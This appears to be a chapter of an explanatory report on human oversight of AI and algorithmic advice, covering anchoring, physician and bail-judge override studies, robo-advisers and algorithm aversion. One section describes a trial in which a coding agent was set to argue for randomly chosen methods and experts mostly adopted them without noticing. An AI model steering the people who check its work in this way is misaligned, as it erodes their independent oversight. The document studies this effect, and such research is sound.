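The first answer a person sees tends to pull their later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads "probably cancer" before opening the image is likely to look for signs of cancer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they first saw an explanation written by a language model.

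A recommendation can also change the evidence people later collect. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for a rare invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

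The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
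|---|---|---|---|
| **Working drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look right. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

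That explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because both groups recovered equally often. The physicians probably paid too much attention to patients who took the drug and got better, and less to the many who recovered without treatment. The average physician saw about 16 treated patients recover among the "highly sensitive" and 8 among the others. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality.

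In the experiment where the drug worked, each physician withheld it from about 13 "less sensitive" patients, about 7 more of whom would have recovered with it. In the experiment where it didn't work, patients took a drug that in real life might have replaced an effective one.

These experiments provide stronger evidence about the effect of labels than about the effect of AI, because no group received the same labels from a human expert. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were also no more likely to follow it. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and medicine trains them to follow established classifications. That is a better defence of their treatment decisions than of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also give reason to doubt that outcome feedback, which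 Berger and colleagues associated with better teams, will be enough, because people learn little from outcomes if the AI's advice has determined which ones they see.

### A fluent case persuades

In February 2026, Shaw and Nave, two academics at the Wharton business school, coined the term "cognitive surrender". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes their definition, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". A doctor who weighs the software's argument hasn't surrendered in this sense, even if she ends up agreeing. Their wider "Tri-System" theory adds AI, as a third system outside the head, to fast intuition and slow deliberation. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* draws on this theory to explain why doctors mishandle AI advice.

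TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments, released by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in July 2026, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always reply that they didn't know. When they saw an AI's suggestion, which was always wrong, far fewer admitted that they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what people managed without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. AI is rarely wrong every time, so everyday use should mislead people less than these experiments did.

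These people didn't know the answers. Specialists might resist better because they can judge an argument on its merits. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, tested this in a trial they published on 27 October 2026 (date from The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*).

Their participants were 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, which means working out causes and effects from data. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8. The other 11 chose to work without an agent. The trial went as follows:

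1. Each analyst studied an advisory programme run by a fictional farmers' cooperative and recommended whether to expand it or stop it.
2. On the way, the analyst made four choices about method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of cost.
3. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this.
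4. The agent argued for that option. It was not allowed to distort the data, and it had to change its position if the evidence went against it.

Because a coin flip determined which option the agent recommended, any agreement above 50% is due to the agent. Suppose nine analysts in ten would measure yield per hectare whatever the agent recommended. The coin would select that option half the time, so the analysts' choices would still match the agent's recommendation in 50% of cases.

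The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice: 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for how to weight the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to include. The 86% average is what one would expect if the agent had determined 72% of the choices and had no effect on the rest, where the analysts would have picked its option half the time.

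Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Most of the switching was therefore a response to the agent's argument.

Few analysts acknowledged this influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from an AI. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent influenced this group about as much as it influenced those who said the agent had led. Asking people is therefore a poor way to find out whether they made up their own minds.

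The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid notes that this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. By this stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold for the programme to meet, so they had less discretion. But the agent's earlier advice had helped to determine those results.

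The agents also seemed useful. Analysts who used one finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who didn't. Serious errors of method were made by 3 of the 50 analysts with an agent and 6 of the 11 without. But the analysts chose which group to join, and those who worked without an agent had less experience, so the agents may not have caused either difference.

TecnoAndroid objects that accepting a convincing argument for a sound method doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual independence. This is fair for any single analyst. If a colleague had made an equally good case for yield per hectare, agreeing would have been sensible. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect, and ordinary agents may push less. The objection is less convincing for the group as a whole, because half of the analysts, chosen at random,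 heard a good case for one method and half heard a good case for the other, and nearly all found the case they heard convincing.

### When neither option is wrong

The four choices in this trial contained no errors, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have approved them all. A biopsy can show a doctor that an accepted diagnosis was wrong, but no test could have shown an analyst that yield per hectare was the wrong measure, because it was a reasonable one. People usually argue for giving a human the final say because the human will catch errors. Here the analyst could only contribute by choosing between reasonable alternatives, and the agent mostly made that choice.

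An AI analyst can also choose its methods arbitrarily. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked one to estimate how features of a survey affected people's answers. When the AI worked in the programming language R, it reported effects for individuals every time. When it worked in Python, it reported effects for the whole population. Both are legitimate, but the choice depended on which software libraries are popular in each language, not on the research question. In another analysis, choices of method changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had decided that the assumptions behind that analysis didn't hold, but none of the AI's runs reached that conclusion.

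The damage appears when many people use the same model. If ten research teams consult agents with the same preference, their studies may agree and look like ten independent confirmations. The estimates of 110 and 106 illustrated the same problem of shared errors, except that here nobody can point to an error. Obozrevatel mentions AI safety research as a field where this matters especially, because AI agents already run experiments and analyse results there, and people are supposed to check them independently.

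Rejecting the AI's advice may not restore that independence. The Transmitter points out that a person can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions from those they started with. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, describes a related mistake, the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which people believe they have considered every possibility but have considered only those the AI showed them.

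One proposal from the trial is to have the agent argue for both options. Analysts could go further and have it carry out both. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 analyses, which an agent could run quickly. If the programme passes the threshold in 15 of them, the agent's choices hardly affect the result. If it passes in 8, the cooperative should know that its decision depends on a judgement about method, so that a person can make that judgement deliberately.

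### The reviewer cannot see the error

Sometimes there is a right answer, but the reviewer sees nothing to show that the AI has missed it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) notes that diagnostic AI typically gives doctors only its result, not its reasoning. The doctor then has to judge the advice by comparing it with her own opinion, which may also be wrong.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when such an AI breaks down. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave its answer for each recording, and the researchers told all participants that it had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests.

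The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the task.

After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, every mistake there matched the AI's answer. The physicians would have made some of these mistakes without the AI. But half of the participants also classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly from block to block. The recordings had therefore not become much harder,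 and the physicians did worse because of the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for human oversight. The stricter one requires the physician and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, while the other requires them only to do no worse than the physician alone. In the first block, the physicians failed the stricter standard, scoring 81% against the AI's 90%. In the other three, they rejected many of the failing AI's wrong answers and did better than it, but they still did worse than people had done without it.

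After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. A rough model shows why the decline was hard to notice. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 10 cases | Disagreements in 1,000 cases | How often the physician is right when they disagree |
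|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 300 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 5 | 500 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 750 | 100% |

The physician can count her disagreements with the AI, but she can't see who is right. A rise from three disagreements in ten cases to four or five could easily be chance. Deferring is also sensible in the first block, when the AI is right in three out of four disagreements. By the second block it is a mistake, but she has little evidence of the change.

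A physician who still believes that the AI is 96% accurate will read each new disagreement as a sign that she is getting worse. Consistent with this, physicians' confidence in their own answers fell earlier in the experiment than their trust in the AI did. Those who judged first lost confidence even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, although those answers were as good as before.

The experiment was artificial. The AI broke down quickly and completely, and the physicians had no other information about the patients. The mismatched pictures also make it unclear what caused the poor result in the last block. A slower decline in the AI's performance would probably be harder to notice in a busy clinic, but a doctor there could also examine the patient.

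### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Physicians did no better when they formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, although Schlicker and colleagues expected this remedy for anchoring to help. In the last block, 52% of the final answers were right among physicians who judged first, compared with 65% among those who saw the AI's answer at the start. With only 24 people in each group, a difference of that size in a single block could be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

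The result seems to conflict with research that Columbia DBMI describes, in which people deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. Judging first may reduce anchoring but not help a physician who reaches the right answer, sees that a supposedly excellent AI disagrees, and concludes that she must have made a mistake. The analysts who switched 60% of the time had also stated a preference first. But the clinicians in four of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined also judged first, and they usually kept their answers, right or wrong. People's confidence in their first answer probably matters more than whether they gave one.

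### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations help if they make errors easier to spot, but do harm if they only make the advice more convincing. Macnamara cites research in which detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, while less detailed ones prompted people to question the system. In the Columbia research, the physicians who deferred most had first read a language model's explanation. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Berger and colleagues that explanations without feedback were associated with worse results than the AI achieved alone.

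An explanation's content matters as well as its length. In-Mind argues that technical details, such as which variables an AI weighed most heavily, are often unhelpful and sometimes confusing. It would be more useful to tell people which types of case the system handles well and which it tends to get wrong.

An AI could also report its confidence in each answer, so that doctors check the doubtful ones first. This would make errors easier to find, provided the AI reports lower confidence when it is wrong. In-Mind reports that people find percentages hard to use, and suggests "low", "medium" and "high" instead. Schlicker and colleagues also recommend signs of uncertainty, but neither they nor the other 2026 experiments described here tested them. An AI that has broken down may still report high confidence. The heart-sound experiment suggests how harmful that could be, since the physicians had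 a confident figure to rely on, 96%, that was no longer true.

### Training people on the AI's errors

*Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, proposed training them on selected cases that show where an AI does well and badly. At the time, nobody knew how well this would work. General courses about AI don't seem to be enough. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors, then diagnosed six cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias.

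The trial shows only that trained physicians can still be misled. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The course covered language models in general. A doctor who has seen twenty scans that her own software got wrong might learn something more useful, such as that the software mislabels old scars as tumours.

According to The Straits Times, airlines train pilots in how each mode of their automation works and how it can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand from time to time. This is more promising than the general instructions that Parasuraman and Manzey found ineffective, perhaps because pilots learn it for a particular aircraft. But the newspaper gives no figures for how much the training helps.

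### Holding reviewers responsible

There is little good evidence that people check recommendations more carefully when they have to answer for the result, though organisations often hope they will. Payments and penalties barely helped in the July experiments. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on the algorithm. They may have wanted a decision they could defend, and agreeing with a 96% accurate system is easy to defend. Making reviewers responsible also doesn't give them more time or better information, and a shortage of either would explain many of the errors described here.

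### Planting known errors

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that organisations test their reviewers by planting errors among the cases they check and measuring how many they catch. He also proposes setting limits beyond which the AI must pass a case on. In his view, an organisation that can't show that its reviewers catch errors doesn't really have a human in the loop.

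Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, proposes this without a trial to support it. It is a valid way to measure oversight, and the heart-sound study and the ChatGPT trial both used the same principle. But a hospital also has to count how often its doctors reject correct reports, since a doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Planted errors might also keep people alert. If the software is wrong on 1 scan in 100 and the department plants 4 more errors in every 100, a doctor who checks will find an error five times as often. By the earlier arithmetic, finding each one then takes her about two hours of checking instead of ten. But the department can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so its doctors may become good at spotting those and still miss a new one. Planting errors also doesn't work where two options are both defensible, as in the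 trial with the analysts, because neither option is an error.

### Watching the whole system

Some failures are too gradual for any one doctor to detect. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can follow thousands of cases, look for these. In the table of disagreements, when the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a doctor who sees ten cases can expect one or two more disagreements, which is almost no evidence that the AI has become less accurate. A hospital that sees 1,000 cases can expect about 150 more, far more than chance would produce, and it can notice the increase before anyone knows the right diagnoses.

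If disagreements rise, the hospital would have to examine a sample of the cases to find out whether the software or the doctors have changed. It would also need to know what the doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer, because if a doctor switches to that answer, her final decision won't show that she disagreed. This is a good reason to have doctors judge first, even if it doesn't improve their decisions. In the heart-sound study, the physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate as before while the AI failed. A hospital that compared those answers with the AI's could have found the fault that most of the physicians missed.

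## Do people improve an algorithm's decisions when they overrule it?

A doctor can also err by rejecting correct advice. Field studies suggest that most people make an algorithm's decisions worse when they overrule it, while a minority improve them. The argument for following a formula is much older than modern AI.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it the same way every time, for example by adding up points for age and past convictions. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both on outcomes such as college grades and reoffending, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

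In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did so in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made no clear difference.

One reason is that a formula always gives the same result for the same file, while an expert may judge it differently on different days. A formula's weights can also be based on thousands of recorded outcomes, most of which no single expert has seen.

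These studies mainly compare experts with formulas, so they don't establish what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and may overrule it. As with the house prices, someone less accurate than the formula overall might still improve on it. But Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview. An interview is the kind of source that should give a person an advantage over a formula, so this finding is a reason not to assume that extra information helps.

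### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can test overrides in an experiment by giving people cases with known answers. In real settings, the decision often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and a company never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release before trial, and their choices differ slightly. The judge's decisions take effect.

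| Defendants | Number | Missed court or committed a new offence |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 70 | 9 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown, because the judge jailed them |
| Both would jail | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 misbehaved, or 15%. The algorithm would have released ten people the judge jailed, and its figure would be 11% if none of them misbehaved and 24% if all of them did. So we can't tell from the records who chose better. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also makes learning hard for the judge, because she never finds out when she has jailed someone needlessly.

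A second difficulty is that the algorithm may predict only part of what the decision-maker cares about. A judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant because he would lose his job if he were jailed. A study that measured only missed court dates and new offences would count her decision as a mistake.

### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with both difficulties in a study of 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

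To estimate what the unseen defendants would have done, the researchers used the differences between judges:

1. The court assigned judges by shift, so judges working at similar times received a similar mix of defendants. Some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.
2. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to an imaginary judge who released everyone. This gave the misconduct rate to expect if the algorithm released that whole group.
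3. Repeating this for different risk scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people will have the same misconduct rate as an algorithm that releases the same number. Her rate will differ only if she ranks defendants differently from the algorithm.

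About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This result is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

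The main result also depends on extending the lines correctly. Without assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the outcome most favourable to the judges beyond that point, the share was still at least 87%.

Differences in aims probably don't explain the result. Bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas judges at sentencing may pursue several aims. The share of judges who did worse hardly changed (91%) when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The less accurate judges also weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too.

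### Why a randomised study favoured the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. A judge decided whether to release each person on a signature or demand cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores risk from age and eight facts about criminal history.

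An error here is either releasing someone who then offends or demanding cash from someone who would not have offended. Nobody can count errors of the second kind directly. But their share equals the share of all defendants who would not offend if released, minus the share whom the judge releases and who don't offend. Random assignment makes the first of these the same, on average, with and without the tool, so it cancels:

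- Change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who don't

If the recommendations led the judge to release two more harmless people in every hundred and no more offenders, the error rate would fall by two percentage points, even though nobody knew the original rate.

The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They raised the judge's rate of agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases. This fits *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, which concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

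Because the trial never let the tool decide alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out the best and worst results it could have had. The range was fairly narrow because the judge rarely demanded cash from someone the tool would have released on a signature (fewer than one in ten of all cases). The tool alone would have made more unnecessary demands for cash than the judge, and more errors overall in predicting violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though any model tested by 2025 is now old.

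The tool's harshness probably explains much of the conflict with the other bail study. In cases decided without the tool, the judge required cash bail from about 25% of defendants, while the tool would have recommended it for about 36%. A hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 5 of whom would commit a violent crime if released, shows why this matters.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Future offenders among them | Unnecessary bail | Offenders released | Errors |
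|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at its own cut-off | 36 | 5 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Judge | 25 | 3 | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Tool set to the judge's rate | 25 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 22 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the tool does at its own cut-off, although the tool is better at picking out the dangerous defendants. When an outcome is this rare, counting both kinds of error equally favors lenient decisions, and releasing everyone would produce only 5 errors.

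The two studies therefore tested different things. The Wisconsin trial found that the county would not make fewer errors by obeying this tool as configured. Angelova and colleagues found that the algorithm usually chooses better than the judge when both must release the same number of people. The studies also covered different tools and courts, and the judging in Wisconsin may have been unusually good. But if a tool's main fault is a harsh cut-off, whoever sets the rules can move it, which would be more reliable than hoping that a judge overrides the right cases.

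### What an override costs the person who makes it

Judges also consider how a decision might affect them personally. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results are consistent with the recommendation changing how risky certain decisions are for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person reoffends.

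Public scrutiny before elections also changed how often judges overruled an algorithm, but it did not make them better at it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the overrides they gave up before the election had apparently neither prevented nor caused much of it.

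### Hiring managers and child-welfare screeners

Employers also don't see how the applicants they reject would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whom they liked. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the companies introduced the test. But managers who more often hired yellow applicants over available green ones had employees who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar to other managers'.

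Managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired that person later, which let the researchers see some outcomes that would usually have stayed hidden. These applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. A manager might accept a shorter stay in return for better work, but the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised productivity where they could measure it.

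The best evidence for overrides comes from a technical error in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate, and the tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the tool received wrong information about some families, so it displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

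The screeners followed the tool less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The physicians in the heart-sound study had nothing comparable to check the AI against, which may be why so few of them noticed its failure.

This study shows that screeners noticed bad inputs, but it doesn't show that they protected more children, because a correct score doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The screeners may also have had broader aims than the tool was built to serve. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and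 white children. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 points. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on values, which predictive accuracy doesn't measure.

### Investors who steer their adviser

Investment decisions largely avoid the problem of unseen outcomes, because market prices show what a rejected portfolio would have earned. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a May 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman that uses this. They obtained 3,141 conversations from February to June 2024 between investors and an AI adviser that ran on ChatGPT models. The AI recommended 4,535 portfolios, and the investors bought about 10% of them.

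The researchers measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by how much the portfolio's returns fluctuate. Over two quarters, each extra message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower ratio, and naming a particular stock or fund was associated with a 9.5% lower one. The portfolios were riskier but did not earn more. Investors steered the AI towards investments that had recently done well and fewer holdings.

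The portfolios investors finally bought also had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they turned down, again because of higher risk. Investors were more likely to buy when the AI's language was optimistic and when the conversation ended during market hours, neither of which indicates a good portfolio.

These are associations. People who write more messages may want riskier investments, and for them a lower Sharpe ratio isn't necessarily a mistake. Differences between investors can't fully explain the results, though, because the last portfolio in a conversation consistently did worse than the first. But an investor may reveal a taste for risk only after seeing the first suggestion, and the results cover just a few months of one market.

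Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, ran an experiment in which participants managed a portfolio for ten weeks. Some invested on their own, some received automated advice, and others used a system that carried out its recommendations by default. Automated advisers helped people avoid mistakes and brought their portfolios closer to the best one for them. Carrying out the recommendations by default worked significantly better than giving advice alone.

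Investors can gain from an AI adviser and still lose part of the gain by interfering, like the doctor in the example of the 100 scans. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied an investment platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Investors who adopted it shifted 7.6 percentage points towards index funds and away from individual stocks. This cut the expected return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios.

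### Algorithm aversion and a partial remedy

People may overrule an algorithm because they judge its mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human, including forecasts of how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and the results were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Every forecaster makes errors on such tasks, so people who drop a model after seeing it err will often switch to something worse.

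The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' test-score percentiles and could use a model that was typically off by 17.5 points. Only about a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a later experiment, people accepted the model about as readily with a 2-point limit as with a 10-point limit. People who could adjust the forecasts also predicted more accurately than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

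People thus seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. A limit of 2 points also means that no adjustment can add more than 2 points to the error. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes the same trade-off in finance, where people rely more on automated advice when they keep some control but may make it less effective by interfering.

The remedy is harder to apply to a yes-or-no decision, because a judge can't adjust a decision to release someone by two points. In the 2018 experiments, one group could change the model's forecasts by any amount, but in only 10 of 20 cases, and they also accepted the model readily. A court could similarly limit the number of overrides instead, although nobody has shown that judges would save them for the right cases.

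Aversion to algorithms is also far from universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. A recent experiment with teachers suggests that the direction of the advice matters too.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of schoolwork already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

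| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less if they thought an AI had given it. The remaining error was 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and about 14% larger in the raw averages. When the mark was too lenient, believing that an AI had given it made no significant difference.

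It isn't clear why teachers left the harsh mark alone. Goulas and colleagues suggest that they thought the AI competent, but also report that teachers rated its ability below a colleague's. The larger problem may have nothing to do with AI. The suggested mark was 3 points off, and the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, whichever label they saw, even though they had the right answers in front of them. Some may have had other reasons for their marks, since several commented that they would normally consider illness or a difficult home life.

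### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

How often people override an algorithm isn't a reliable sign of how well they decide. Hiring managers who made more exceptions did worse, but the bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did. The defendants in their overrides also looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. The judges who beat the algorithm were no more experienced than the others and didn't differ in politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, which was the only clear difference in background.

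The better and worse judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model of each judge that predicted her decisions from the algorithm's inputs. A judge who does better than her model must be getting something useful from other information. The better judges did, but whatever else the worse judges considered made their decisions less accurate than their models' predictions.

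The records show some of what misled them. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings that court staff had added to the file. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they gave far more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money. These patterns are only suggestive, because nobody randomly changed what the judges considered.

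The child-welfare screeners fit the same pattern, because they knew facts about the family that contradicted a wrong score. The investors mostly didn't have such facts. A stock's recent rise is public, so the AI could have taken it into account if it were useful. A person who overrules an algorithm should therefore be able to name a fact that it lacks and say why that fact has predicted the outcome in the past, rather than rely on a strong feeling about the case or a vivid memory of another one.

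An improved algorithm might be able to use much of the information that helped the better judges. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted under five minutes, so the useful facts may already be in the report. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to focus on those facts until an algorithm uses them.

A court could also let only the better judges overrule the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. Judges in the study who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how any one judge performed.

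## How well do other ways of dividing authority work?

A court that can't tell which judges to trust with overrides could instead change what it asks judges to decide. An AI could settle the cases that are easy for it and leave the rest to people, people and AI could vote, or the AI could narrow the options a person chooses from. These arrangements have often produced better decisions than the AI alone or a person advised by it, but most of them reduce a person's power over individual cases.

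### Leaving the hard cases to a person

The simplest version of deferral passes on whatever the system is unsure about. In an invented example, software reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. It is confident about 800 of them and right on 768. It is unsure about the other 200 and right on 132, but the doctor would be right on 160 of those. If she decides only these 200:

- Deferral = 768 + 160 = 928 correct, or 92.8%

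The doctor has to be better than the software only on the scans she receives. She reads a fifth as many scans as she would if she decided every case.

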